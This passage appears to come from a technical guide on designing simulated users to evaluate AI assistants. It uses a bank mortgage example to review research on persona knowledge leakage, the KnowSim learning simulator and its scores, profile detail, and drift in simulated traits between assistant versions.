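Leakage rates for simulated children are a poor guide to the rates for simulated bank customers. A pupil taking a reading test has to answer every question, so any ability beyond the child's shows, whereas a bank customer can get through a whole conversation without revealing what they know about mortgages. To play a child, the model also has to read and reason less well than it normally does, while an adult novice may reason well and lack only a few facts. Both differences should make the adult easier for the model to play.

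The remedy from the reading test doesn't carry over easily, though. It works because most of the answers are in the text, which the software can remove, whereas knowledge about mortgages is in the model itself.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, provide the best evidence about adult consumers. They told each simulated consumer that it had never heard of an obscure product, brand or organisation and asked it for a rating from 1 to 7. Each consumer also rated an invented counterpart, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a real supplement. If the simulated consumers ignored what the model knew, the two ratings should have been about the same.

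The 88 real items with good reputations scored 0.32 points higher on average than their invented counterparts, and the difference was positive for all five models. Yet in a smaller test with two of the models, the simulated consumers never claimed to know a real item in 192 answers. The leak is modest compared with the gap for expert personas, which rated items with good reputations at least 2.8 points above those with bad ones. Some of the 0.32-point difference may come from real names looking more convincing than invented ones. Lee and colleagues didn't test real consumers, so we don't know how people would have rated the same names.

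The result still suggests that asking a persona what it knows is an unreliable way to check it. The bank's novice could follow its instruction to deny having heard of early repayment charges and still be reluctant to overpay with the full £15,000, as if it knew about them.

Human raters have been fairly positive about adult personas. In *Ask or Answer* (2026), three annotators judged how well simulated users reflected their assigned health literacy and beliefs. The average score was 3.87, and 76% of samples scored 4 or 5. But raters can judge only what appears in the messages, and they could easily miss a customer who is cautious for reasons the customer shouldn't know.

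The bank therefore needs to measure leakage in its own tests. A reader should check whether the novice mentions a charge first, and should also note any decision that makes sense only if the novice already knew something on the "don't know" list.

### Whether an expert can know more than the model

Telling a model that it is a mortgage adviser changes how it writes but gives it no new facts about mortgages. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) tested expert personas on six open models. Accuracy on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest personas and to 66.3% with the longest. On the financial literacy test, the instruction "You are a financial advisor" lowered GPT-4's score from 99.3% to 97.4%. These models are small or old, and newer ones may not lose any accuracy, but neither result suggests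 that a persona adds knowledge.

A simulated expert can therefore catch only the mistakes that the underlying model can recognise, and if the model's knowledge is out of date, the expert may object to correct advice. If the bank uses the same model for the assistant and the expert, both may rely on the same false rule, and the expert will never challenge it.

Testers can supply the knowledge that a simulated expert lacks. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026), the simulated maths expert has the correct answer and can point out a wrong step, but must not reveal or hint at the answer. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), the track's organisers built simulated experts from documents. Because they couldn't stop the base model from also using what it already knew, they removed questions it could answer without the documents.

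The bank's expert should have an up-to-date summary of how fixed-rate mortgages and early repayment charges work, but should still not be given the recommended £7,500. The expert also needs a list of things they don't know, because a retired mortgage adviser may know little about pensions or tax, while the model playing them knows a good deal about both.

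## Simulating a user who learns during the conversation

The bank's longest novice persona lists four things the customer doesn't know, but it doesn't specify how the list should change once the assistant explains one of them. The model playing the customer might continue as if it had never heard of an early repayment charge, or as if it understood the charge perfectly after a single sentence. Either way, the bank learns little about whether the explanation was good.

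Educational software has long tracked what each student knows. In the classic method, *knowledge tracing*, the software estimates whether the student has mastered each skill and updates the estimate after every right or wrong answer. *StudentSim* (2026) points out that such methods update only from marked answers, so they can't model how an explanation or a hint changes what the student knows. A simulated customer has to model that change, because the bank wants to see what effect the assistant's explanation has.

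KnowSim, a simulator published in August (Lee, Jin and colleagues, *KNOWSIM*, 2026), is built around a user who learns during the conversation. It keeps the user's knowledge outside the language model, in a record that ordinary code updates after each reply. A model still writes the user's messages, but the code determines what the user has learned.

### The concepts and the starting point

For each question, GPT-5.2 splits a reference answer into 10 to 30 concepts, each small enough to explain in two to four sentences. It then draws an arrow from one concept to another if a person couldn't understand the second without the first, but not if the first would merely help. Every simulated user and every assistant gets the same graph.

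For each concept, the user is in one of four states, numbered from 0 to 3:

- **Unaware (0):** the user has never come across the concept.
- **Struggling (1):** they have seen the term but get it wrong when they use it.
- **Partial (2):** they have a rough idea, with gaps.
- **Knows well (3):** they can use the concept correctly and explain it.

The expertise level sets the starting mix.

| Level | Knows well | Partial | Struggling | Unaware |
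|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Intermediate | 55% | 15% | 20% | 10% |
| Advanced | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0% |

KnowSim fills in the most basic concepts first, so a simulated user never starts out knowing a conclusion well but unaware of the concepts it depends on.

### What happens in one turn

First, Gemini 3 Flash writes the user's message in one or two sentences, based on the conversation and the state of every concept. The message should correctly use concepts the user knows well and make mistakes with those the user is struggling with. It must not mention concepts the user is unaware of. The model also receives a list of concepts the user is ready to learn, which the user may ask about but shouldn't be able to apply.

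The precision of the user's message depends on how connected their knowledge is. For each concept, KnowSim calculates what share of the neighbouring concepts the user at least partly understands, then averages these shares. If the average is 60% or more, the user asks precise questions. Between 30% and 60%, the questions are vague, and below 30%, the user mostly follows the assistant's lead.

The prompt has to name the concepts the simulated user is unaware of to forbid them, so knowledge can leak into the user's messages, as it does with any prompted novice. But a leak doesn't directly raise the user's recorded knowledge, because only the assistant's replies can do that.

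After the assistant replies, a second call to Gemini 3 Flash labels every concept in the graph as well explained, shallow or not mentioned. To count as well explained, a concept needs something like a worked example or a derivation. A bare definition is labeled shallow, as is any explanation with a factual error. A question can also count as explaining a concept well if it targets a specific gap and the user would have to put the idea into words to answer it.

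Code then applies fixed rules, under which a concept can move up but never down. A good explanation moves a concept up one state. A shallow mention moves it from unaware to struggling but has no effect in any other state.

The user's weakest prerequisite limits how well they can understand a concept. If they are unaware of that prerequisite or struggling with it, the concept can't rise above struggling. If the prerequisite is at partial, the concept can reach partial at most.

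The amount of material matters as well. Each concept that comes up adds to the user's load for that turn: 1.75 if they were unaware of it, 1 if they were struggling, 0.7 at partial and 0.35 if they knew it well. Reasoning about a concept adds more. The user's capacity, $\tau$, is 55% of the number of concepts in the graph, rounded, with a minimum of 2. When the load $L$ is greater than $\tau$, every upward step shrinks by the factor

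$$\eta = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{L-\tau}{\tau}\right)^2}$$

When a reply's load is twice the user's capacity, the user advances only half a step. KnowSim saves this partial progress, so a later explanation can complete the step. In a graph of 20 concepts, the capacity is 11, and a reply that introduces seven unfamiliar concepts exceeds it with a load of 12.25. For an advanced user, a reply covering all 20 concepts would have a load of only 9.

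The conversation ends when the user knows 80% of the concepts well, when the user has been stuck for five turns, or after 15 turns, whichever comes first. The user counts as stuck if at least two of these are true of the five turns: four or more overloaded the user, the user's understanding did not improve on any concept, and the assistant never mentioned any of the concepts.

Taking this decision away from the model brought the length of simulated maths conversations closer to that of real ones. Simulated users with a simple prompt were satisfied after 3.1 turns on average, compared with 8.6 for real people and 9.1 for KnowSim's users.

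### The three scores

*Knowledge Gain* is the total number of steps the user moved up. If $s_0(v)$ and $s_T(v)$ are the user's states for concept $v$ at the start and the end,

$$\text{Knowledge Gain} = \sum_{v} \max\left(0,\; s_T(v) - s_0(v)\right)$$

*Delivery Calibration* measures whether the assistant explained the right things at the right time. For each turn, count the concepts the assistant explained ($E$) and the concepts the user was ready to learn ($Z$), meaning that they didn't yet know them well and the prerequisites allowed real progress. Then count the explained concepts that the user was ready for and that moved up ($A$). With each total taken over the whole conversation,

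$$\text{precision } P = \frac{\text{total } A}{\text{total } E}, \qquad \text{recall } R = \frac{\text{total } A}{\text{total } Z}, \qquad \text{Delivery Calibration} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision falls when the assistant explains things the user already knows or can't follow yet, and recall falls when it leaves out things the user could have learned.

*Cognitive Overload* is the average load as a share of capacity, with each turn capped at 1:

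$$\text{Cognitive Overload} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \min\left(1, \frac{L_t}{\tau}\right)$$

The name is misleading because a user at 80% of capacity in every turn scores 0.8 without ever being overloaded. Because of the cap, a reply slightly over capacity also counts the same as one at three times capacity.

### One reply to two customers

Suppose the bank's graph has only three concepts, each a prerequisite of the next:

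1. **Fixed deal:** the interest rate stays the same until an agreed date.
2. **Early repayment charge:** the bank can charge for paying money back before that date.
3. **Free allowance:** the customer can repay 10% of the balance, here £12,000, before the charge applies.

The assistant explains all three properly in a single reply. The novice was struggling with all of them. The expert knew the first two well and had only a rough idea of the third. Leaving overload aside for the moment, the rules give these results:

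| Concept | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed deal | Struggling → partial | Already knew it well |
| Early repayment charge | Still struggling | Already knew it well |
| Free allowance | Still struggling | Partial → knows well |

The novice can't get any further with the charge until they understand the fixed deal, or with the allowance until they understand the charge. For each customer, the assistant explained three concepts, the customer was ready for one, and they absorbed that one. Precision is 1/3 and recall is 1, so for both customers

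$$\text{Delivery Calibration} = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{3} \times 1}{\frac{1}{3} + 1} = 0.5$$

Knowledge Gain is also 1 for both users, but the assistant was *overreaching* with the novice, since two of its explanations came too early, and two of its explanations to the expert were *redundant*.

The developers can't fix this by cutting the same explanation from every reply. If they cut the explanation of the fixed deal, the expert's score would rise to 0.67, but the novice would learn nothing. The assistant would score a perfect 1 with each user if it explained only the fixed deal to the novice and only the allowance to the expert. The bank therefore needs to see which explanations were wasted and why, as well as the overall score.

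Three concepts are too few for KnowSim's overload rule. If all three counted, the novice's load would be 3, exceeding the capacity of 2. The novice would then take 0.8 of a step towards understanding the fixed deal and would have to hear about it again before the recorded state changed. The expert's load would be 1.4, which is below capacity.

### Comparison with 705 human conversations

To test whether KnowSim's scores match people's experiences, Lee and colleagues collected 705 conversations from 235 participants, three each, and released them as KnowChat. They used a ten-question test to divide participants into novice, intermediate and advanced users. Some participants were given competition maths problems to solve, while others chose a field such as psychology or visual arts and worked through expert-level questions.

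Each participant tried either three teaching styles with the same model or three models with the same basic instructions. The styles were comprehensive (explain everything), Socratic (mostly ask questions) and adaptive (judge the user's level from each message). Afterwards, participants rated how well the explanations suited their level, whether there was too much information at once, and the overall quality. In maths, they also took a test before and after each conversation.

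The main measure is *sign agreement*. For instance, if human novices rated the adaptive style above the comprehensive one, there is agreement if KnowSim's simulated novices did too. Lee and colleagues left out pairs where the human ratings differed very little.

KnowSim agreed with people on 27 of 37 comparisons in maths (73%) and 26 of 35 on the expert questions (74%). Guessing would get about half right. Most of KnowSim's advantage over guessing came from novices, with agreement on 23 of their 25 comparisons but only 30 of the other 47. The rate was 62% for advanced users answering expert questions and no better than guessing for intermediate users in maths. The researchers suggest that novices mostly judge a conversation by whether they are learning, which KnowSim tracks, while people who know more also care about other things.

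Several of the comparisons use different ratings of the same conversations, so they aren't independent. This makes 53 agreements out of 72 somewhat weaker evidence than it would normally be, but the novice result is strong enough that the overlap probably doesn't matter much.

There is much less evidence that updating the user's knowledge makes a simulator better at predicting which conversations people will like. Lee and colleagues compared KnowSim with three simpler simulators based on SimulatorArena. The best of these received a profile and the user's starting knowledge but never updated that knowledge. On overall quality, the only score all the simulators share, KnowSim agreed with people in 17 of 22 comparisons (77%), only one more than this baseline (73%).

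KnowSim's main advantage is that it provides scores the baselines can't, though some are more trustworthy than others. Cognitive Overload agreed with people's ratings in 75% of comparisons on maths and 79% on expert questions. Delivery Calibration was the weakest, at 67% and 64%, and its correlation with human ratings on expert questions was close to zero (0.08). Participants rated calibration by answering a single question about whether the explanations suited their level, which may partly explain the weak agreement.

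KnowChat also shows why a bank shouldn't rely on satisfaction scores. In maths, people who rated their conversations more highly tended to learn slightly less (a correlation of −0.27). The simulator's separate measure of learning did reasonably well in maths, matching the test results in 75% of comparisons.

Simulated users engaged with 71% to 78% of the concepts in a maths problem, compared with 48% to 56% for people. As soon as KnowSim's user is ready for a new concept, it tends to ask about it, whereas people skip what doesn't interest them. In the bank's test, a simulated mortgage customer would probably ask about the allowance eventually, while many real customers would have left by then.

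### How the best model changes with the user

Lee and colleagues then tested nine models on 60 questions, with a novice, an intermediate and an advanced user for each. They ranked the models on the three scores and on overall quality, as judged by another model. The table shows five of the nine. The last three columns give the average of the four ranks, where lower is better.

| Model | Novices' Knowledge Gain | Novices' Cognitive Overload | Average rank: novice | Intermediate | Advanced |
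|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.2 | 0.875 | 3.25 | 4.75 | 1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3 | 0.882 | 3.25 | 2.50 | 3.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 15.1 | 0.936 | 3.25 | 5.75 | 6.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 15.5 | 0.945 | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.9 | 0.940 | 5.50 | 5.50 | 7.75 |

Gemini 3.1 Flash tied for first when the users were novices but for sixth when they were advanced. DeepSeek V4 taught novices the most but also overloaded them more than almost any other model. The judge gave its conversations with novices 6.5 out of 10, compared with 8.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company choosing a model for beginners would have to weigh how much they learn against how comfortable the conversation is.

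The table is useful as evidence that rankings can depend on the user, but not for choosing a model today, because the models are a generation or more old and ran with their reasoning modes off. Llama 4 Maverick, the oldest of the nine, came out in April 2025, GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.7*, Opus 4.7 ranked third among the models Epoch tracked at its release and now ranks 30th out of 240.

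Even that evidence is weaker than it looks for advanced users. Their Knowledge Gain ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the nine models, so on average they moved up less than one step on one concept. The ranking of models for advanced users therefore depends on very small differences, and KnowSim also agrees less well with people at this level.

Novices and advanced users differed more in why explanations were wasted. With novices, 65% of the concepts that the assistants explained were wasted through overreaching (37% because the user lacked a prerequisite and 28% because of overload), and only 11% led to any progress. With advanced users, 89% of the concepts explained were redundant and 3% led to progress.

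Some of this follows from the test's setup. Advanced users start out knowing 80% of the concepts well, so an assistant that picked concepts to explain at random would be redundant at least 80% of the time. The count also seems to include concepts that a reply only touched on. It covers 214,642 explanations across 1,620 conversations (nine models, 60 questions and three levels). That is about 130 per conversation, or at least nine per reply, which is more than most replies could properly explain. If so, an assistant that used the term "early repayment charge" in passing with an expert might be marked redundant, even though the expert would find the term normal.

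Still, the general pattern agrees with research on people. Beginners benefit from more structure and guidance, and experts from less, which education researchers call the *expertise reversal effect*. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* describes a meta-analysis that supports it.

### What the rules take for granted

Lee and colleagues based the update rules on theories of learning, but the rules are much simpler than real learning. The bank should check whether a result would still hold if the rules changed slightly.

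The graph matters most. The novice can probably understand "you can pay off £12,000 for free" without knowing what an early repayment charge is. If the bank deletes the arrow between those two concepts, the novice in the worked example absorbs two concepts out of three. Precision rises to 2/3, and Delivery Calibration rises from 0.5 to 0.8 for the same reply. A language model draws these arrows, so someone who knows the bank's customers should check them before anyone interprets a score.

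The rules also reward repetition. In the three-concept example, again leaving overload aside, an assistant that sent the novice the same reply four times would bring them to full mastery, because each repetition moves at least one concept up. A real customer who didn't understand an explanation the first time would need a different one. The repeated reply would earn a Delivery Calibration of 0.67 over the whole conversation, higher than after the first reply. Explaining one concept at a time would score 0.86 but take six replies.

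Knowledge Gain counts familiarity as well as understanding. In a graph of 20 concepts, a novice is unaware of 10, and a shallow mention is enough to move each one up to "struggling". An assistant could therefore add up to 10 points by naming terms the novice still can't use. The best model's average gain for novices was 15.5, so these points could be a substantial part of the score.

The user's own thinking adds to their load but not to their knowledge. A customer who works out for themselves that £15,000 is over the limit isn't counted as having learned it unless the assistant also explains the point. This seems wrong, since people often learn things by working them out.

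KnowSim's users never forget anything within a conversation. Yuan and colleagues say a simulator of learning should model forgetting, and they note that a realistic student may do worse once the teacher stops helping. To allow for forgetting, TASA, a tutoring system described in the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), gradually lowers its estimate of skills the student has already mastered. Forgetting probably matters little in a ten-minute chat about a mortgage, although a customer could easily mix up the £12,000 they can repay without a charge with the £7,500 they should repay. It would matter much more if the bank wanted to simulate a customer who comes back a month later.

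KnowSim also doesn't record the user's misconceptions. A struggling user should make mistakes, but KnowSim leaves their content to the language model, so the same user could think early repayment is always free in one message and impossible in the next. KnowSim is probably at E2 on the scale Yuan and colleagues propose for reporting how fully a simulator specifies its user's knowledge, because the user's knowledge changes but includes no fixed misconceptions.

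*AdaTutor* (2026) describes a simulated student with a record of what it understands and misunderstands. The record might show that the student has mastered addition but thinks "twice as many" means "two more". After the tutor's feedback, one model call updates the record and a second uses it to write the student's answer. The researchers can also return to the same point in the conversation, try a different reply from the tutor and compare the results. The bank could test two explanations of the early repayment charge this way, on the same confused customer.

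The rules leave advanced users very little to learn. In a graph of 20 concepts, a novice can gain up to 44 steps, an intermediate user 17 and an advanced user 6. The advanced user also starts out knowing 16 concepts well, which already meets KnowSim's 80% threshold for mastery, so the conversation can end after the first exchange. This starting point and the stopping rule seem to explain the low gains more directly than the reason Lee and colleagues give, which is that the simulator lacks emotions such as boredom and frustration. For a useful expert test, the bank would have to add harder concepts to the graph (how the charge changes if the customer moves house, for example) or raise the threshold for mastery.

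Boredom and frustration matter because they affect when real people give up. *PEARL* (2026) presents a student simulator for training tutors. It models engagement separately from knowledge, so a tester can vary one without the other. A bank could do the same to simulate a novice who could follow the explanation but doesn't make the effort.

Finally, KnowSim assumes that the user is there to learn. The participants in KnowChat were, because their task was to understand a problem, but many of the bank's customers only want to know what to do with £15,000. The assistant could correctly tell a customer to keep £7,500 and overpay with the rest, yet teach them almost nothing. It could also explain fixed deals and charges very well, then wrongly recommend overpaying with all the savings. The second conversation would score higher under KnowSim, so the bank still has to score the advice separately.

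## How much detail a persona should contain

A persona can be a single line or a full page, like the short and long versions of the bank's novice. With a single line, the model falls back on defaults, such as long, polite messages, for whatever the line leaves out. A full page overrides more of these defaults but gives the model more instructions that it may fail to follow.

The risk that a model will break at least one instruction grows quickly with the number of instructions in a persona. If a model follows each instruction in 98% of its messages, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in about 90% of messages with five instructions, 67% with 20 and 45% with 40. Real instructions aren't independent, and many apply only to some messages, but tests of simulated users suggest a similar pattern. In the study by Huang and colleagues, for example, GPT-6 Luna did much worse when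 a task tested several traits instead of one.

An instruction that the simulated customer ignores can still do harm, because unimportant instructions can make a model follow the important ones less closely.

### Profiles of students and writers

The most direct evidence on how much detail helps comes from SimulatorArena. It contains 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants, 450 about competition maths problems and 459 about writing an email, blog post or story. People rated each conversation from 1 to 10. Their experiences differed a lot even with the same assistant and the same task. In 12 of 34 pairs of people who worked on the same maths problem with the same tutor, one person solved it and the other didn't.

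Dou and colleagues then had GPT-4o play these people in new conversations and had a judge model rate the assistants. The basic simulated user knew only the maths problem, or the background to the document. Other versions also had a profile with one or more of these parts:

- knowledge, which in tutoring meant how well the student understood each concept, and in writing meant preferences about the document, such as its tone
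- writing style, with 12 traits for tutoring and 15 for documents, such as grammar mistakes and slang
- interaction style, with 17 traits for tutoring and 13 for documents, such as message length and how often the person asks for clarification.

To compare the simulated users with people, the researchers divided each task's conversations into 27 groups by assistant and by problem difficulty or document type. The table shows how closely the ranking of the groups from simulated conversations matched the ranking from people's ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

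| Simulated user | Tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| No profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Knowledge only | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Writing style only | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Interaction style only | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| All three parts | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| No profile, but a word range for messages | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| All three parts and a word range | 0.74 | 0.64 |

Personas that described only interaction style worked best in tutoring, and the researchers think this is because the goal is fixed. The student has to solve a given problem, so what the tutor does next depends mostly on how the student responds. A student who tries a step gets different help from one who writes "yes please". Writing a document has no fixed answer, and the user has to supply much of the content, so the user's background and preferences matter too.

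Writing style made little difference by itself, probably because assistants handle typos and odd punctuation well. In tutoring, a simulator with a writing-style profile and a word range produced the messages that a judge model was least able to distinguish from a real student's, but the simulator's match with people's ratings was only 0.63. Sounding like a student was apparently not enough to make the tutor behave as it would with a real one.

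In tutoring, the full profile did worse than interaction style alone, apparently because simulated users displayed fewer of their interaction traits when the profile contained more information. Dou and colleagues found this pattern by checking which traits showed up in the conversations, and they conclude that models have difficulty satisfying many constraints at once.

Real students wrote 15.5 words per message on average, while simulated students without a profile wrote 89.5. A profile with only interaction traits reduced the average to 23.5 words, but the full profile, which included the same traits, raised it to 34.7. When the researchers added an explicit word range, the average fell to 18.5 and the match with people's ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.74. The full profile may therefore have done worse in large part because one important instruction had less effect among dozens of others.

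In document writing, the word range alone (0.71) did about as well as the full profile alone (0.70). Combining them was worse than using either alone, which is hard to explain and may be partly luck. The full profile was better than the word range at predicting how people would rate the finished documents (0.81 compared with 0.74), but a profile with only the person's preferences did equally well. If the bank cares mainly about the final advice, its profiles should focus on what the customer knows and wants.

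These gains probably overstate what a profile would add for the bank. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the researchers later used for comparison. If a bad tutor confused a student, the profile might describe someone who struggles and keeps asking for explanations, and that simulated student would make the same tutor look bad again. A bank that writes its personas before launch has no such conversation to copy from. The researchers also picked the best profile for each task after trying eight combinations on the same 27 groups, so some of the best profile's lead is probably luck.

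Profiles also did little to help rank the nine tutors overall. The match with people's ranking was 0.97 without a profile, 0.88 with interaction style and 0.93 with the full profile. With only nine tutors, a few swapped places can produce differences this large. For document writing, the match was poor with every method (0.17 to 0.47), but people had rated seven of the nine assistants almost equally, so there was no clear ranking to reproduce.

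The models are also old. The version of GPT-4o that played the users dates from May 2024, and most of the assistants were released within a few months of it. Newer models may handle long profiles better, but GPT-6 Luna's trouble with several traits at once suggests that the problem remains.

### Rates instead of adjectives

The word range worked better than a general description of message length, and it may also help to specify other aspects of style more precisely. Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues (2026), in *Back in Style*, tested this at the communications company Dialpad. They described eight customers in two ways. In the conventional version, the "Anxious Inquirer" is "hesitant" and "apologetic", with a short description and some example phrases. The other version sets levels for observable features, including high rates of hedging, politeness and questions, and medium-length messages.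 It also includes rules of behaviour, such as sharing full details only when reassured.

Ten models played the customers in 4,103 conversations with five customer-service assistants. Software counted the features, so the results don't depend on a judge model. *Adherence* measures whether customers who should show more of a feature, such as hedging or capitals, actually do. It is 1 if the customers come out in exactly the specified order and 0 if there is no relationship. *Distinctness* is the chance that two conversations by the same customer look more alike than two by different customers.

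| Model playing the customer | Adherence: adjectives | Adherence: rates | Distinctness: adjectives | Distinctness: rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.15 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.09 | −0.07 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

All the OpenAI and Claude models improved. With GPT-5 mini, the largest gains were in features that assistants rarely use, such as "lol", filler words and capitals. Politeness, which assistants show anyway, improved much less.

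The Gemini and Gemma models hardly changed. Their distinctness scores of just over 0.4 are about what one would expect if the persona had no effect, because two conversations by the same customer always covered different problems, while two by different customers sometimes covered the same one and so looked more alike. The lack of change could be due to the models or to how the test was set up. Either way, a bank should check that its persona changes the messages of the model it uses before spending time refining the description.

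The second description used rates instead of adjectives, but it was also longer and included rules against behaving like an assistant, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rates. GPT-5 mini's adherence was 0.18 with adjectives and 0.62 with the full second description. When Konnelly and colleagues removed the rules, adherence fell to 0.49, so about 70% of the gain remained.

These style features are less useful for testing expertise than they look. One of the eight customers was a "tech-savvy expert", and every model failed to make this customer distinct, because the description consists largely of things the expert doesn't do. The bank's mortgage expert would have the same problem, because their expertise is knowing about early repayment charges, and saying "um" less often doesn't show that knowledge.

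Specifying rates can also turn a simulated novice into a caricature. Some models met their targets by repeating "Thank you so much!" or predictably starting sentences with "um". The researchers warn that a simulated customer may sound unnatural even when it follows its description faithfully.

### Traits that change with the assistant

Traits that a persona leaves out cause a different problem when a team compares two versions of an assistant. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, point out that the model playing the user may fill the same gap differently with each version. In their example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. One coach discusses exercise in technical terms, so the model starts to play a serious athlete. The other speaks more generally, and the model plays someone less active. If the second coach gets higher ratings, it may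 be the better coach, or its simulated user may have been easier to please.

In symbols, let $a$ be the version of the assistant, $L$ the traits in the persona and $x$ the traits it leaves out. The average score $Y$ is

$$E[Y \mid a, L] = \sum_x E[Y \mid a, x, L]\;P(x \mid a, L)$$

The first term in the sum is how well version $a$ does with a customer of type $x$, and the second is how often the simulator plays that type. The second term can differ between versions when the users are simulated, but it is the same for both in an experiment that assigns real people to versions at random, because talking to an assistant can't change who someone was beforehand.

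Suppose the bank's persona says only that the customer is 35 and has a mortgage. Version A uses technical language, and the model plays a knowledgeable customer in 70% of conversations. Version B uses plain language, and the model does so in only 30%. Both versions succeed with 90% of knowledgeable customers and 60% of the others. The bank would measure a success rate of 81% for A and 69% for B, and might launch A because of a 12-point difference that comes only from how often the model played a knowledgeable customer.

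To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated user about something the assistant couldn't have changed, such as their citizenship or whether they had already heard of the book under discussion. They ask each question in a separate copy of the conversation, so that one answer can't influence another. If $P_A(z)$ and $P_B(z)$ are the shares of simulated users who give answer $z$ after talking to each version, the difference between the versions is

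$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_z \left|P_A(z) - P_B(z)\right|$$

This difference is 0 if the answers have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. It will usually be slightly above 0 by chance. The bank could ask "Is this your first mortgage?" if the persona doesn't already include the answer. If 80% of simulated customers answer yes after talking to version B and 50% after talking to version A, the difference is 0.3, so the bank has been testing its two versions on different customers.

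The remedy is to specify some of the traits that the persona leaves out. After the conversations, the researchers ask the simulated users about one of these traits, pool the answers from both versions and pick one at random for each persona. They add it to the persona, run both versions again from the beginning and measure the difference again. If it is still too large, they add more traits. Picking from the pooled answers ensures that neither version alone determines the added traits.

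The researchers tested this with six models on opinion surveys, where a leading statement came before the question, and on conversations about books and films, where the assistant was told to be positive or negative about the book or film. Before the adjustment, simulated users' traits that were supposed to stay fixed differed substantially between conditions in most cases. In the surveys, the differences shrank as the personas became more detailed. In the conversations, they shrank clearly for many combinations of model and subject, but barely shrank for GPT-OSS-20B.

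The choice of traits mattered a lot. In the surveys, adding region, income, education and marital status at first made the drift worse for several models, while adding answers to questions about the subject itself reduced it. A bank that adds an age, a town and a job to its persona could therefore make its comparison less reliable. It would do better to specify whether the customer has had a mortgage before and how comfortable they are with percentages.

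The measured effect of the assistant's attitude, or of the leading statement, also shifted during the first few rounds and then settled. That suggests the adjustment removed some distortion, but without human participants in these experiments, no one knows whether the final figures were right. The assistants were also extremely different, with one praising a book and the other criticising it. Two ordinary versions of a bank's assistant would probably cause less drift.

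Lin and colleagues look for the smallest set of traits that reduces the drift enough, because long prompts cost more and can make models perform worse, and each fixed trait narrows the range of customers in the test.

### Life stories and connected facts

A life story can imply many traits without listing them. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026), a Berkeley dissertation, uses first-person stories that a base model writes in response to requests such as "Tell me about yourself." In one, a person in their 60s remembers a childhood in which the family sometimes had 79 cents to last until payday, while their mother couldn't resist buying roses. The story includes no score for thrift or trust, but it makes some attitudes to money much more plausible than others.

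The stories don't state every demographic fact, so the researchers ask each simulated person about their age, education and so on several times to estimate the probability of each answer. They match stories to real survey respondents by multiplying each story's probabilities for the respondent's traits. A story with a 90% chance of belonging to someone over 65 and a 50% chance of belonging to a graduate has a weight of 0.45 for a graduate over 65.

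In three large US opinion surveys, models given life stories reproduced people's answers better than models given a list or short biography of demographic traits. For under-represented groups, the answers were up to 18% closer to people's and up to 27% more consistent. Kang later used longer, interview-style stories, which a second model checked for contradictions, and reports that length and consistency both matter for reproducing how political groups see each other.

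This approach suits opinion research better than the bank's test. The surveys measured how a whole population answers fixed questions, and a story that reproduces the spread of opinions may still produce a customer who asks the wrong thing in a conversation. The childhood story might explain why someone refuses to part with their savings, but it doesn't establish whether they have heard of an early repayment charge. A rubric for following a life story is also difficult to write, whereas a judge can easily check "gives the savings figure only when asked".

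The life-story method also needs a base model. According to Kang, assistant-trained models write short, evasive life stories. When given a full one, they tend to play an idealised version of that person. Most testing tools use assistant-trained models, so pasting a life story into the bank's existing prompt may achieve little.

A few connected facts about the customer's current situation may be enough. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes such facts in each persona, along with personality traits, human flaws and communication settings. One persona is a finance manager working on the purchase of an Irish company, with details about a tax plan for the purchase, a comparison of tax rates in three places and the registration procedure. Because these facts all concern the same problem, the simulated user can add relevant details in later messages without inventing them.

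The researchers removed different parts of 40 personas and compared the resulting conversations on six measures, such as message length and changes of topic. Removing just one of the personality, the flaws or the communication settings significantly changed at most one measure, while removing all three changed five. Removing only the connected facts changed four.

Simulated users put more into their opening message when the persona lacked the connected facts. Later messages were on average 80% as long as the first with the full persona, compared with 58% without the facts. The researchers treat this as a sign that users with the full persona reveal information gradually. The measure is rough because a long message can repeat old information, but the result is consistent with a customer who has more to say after the first message.

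They also tested how real the users seemed, with only 16 transcripts per condition:

| Transcripts | Judged to be from a real user | Naturalness (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 75% | 4.03 |
| Full persona | 72% | 3.88 |
| Reduced persona | 66% | 3.31–3.38 |

The six-point gap between the full and reduced personas equals one transcript out of 16. The judges also agreed with each other no more than chance would predict, so these percentages can't show that the full persona is more convincing. The difference in naturalness is larger and in the same direction, but it comes from the same few transcripts.

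When building personas, Lv and colleagues avoid giving the model sample messages to imitate because they found that samples made the simulated users sound alike. If the bank's prompt includes "sorry, what's a fixed deal?" as an example of how a novice writes, that question may appear in half of the transcripts.

### Deciding which details to keep

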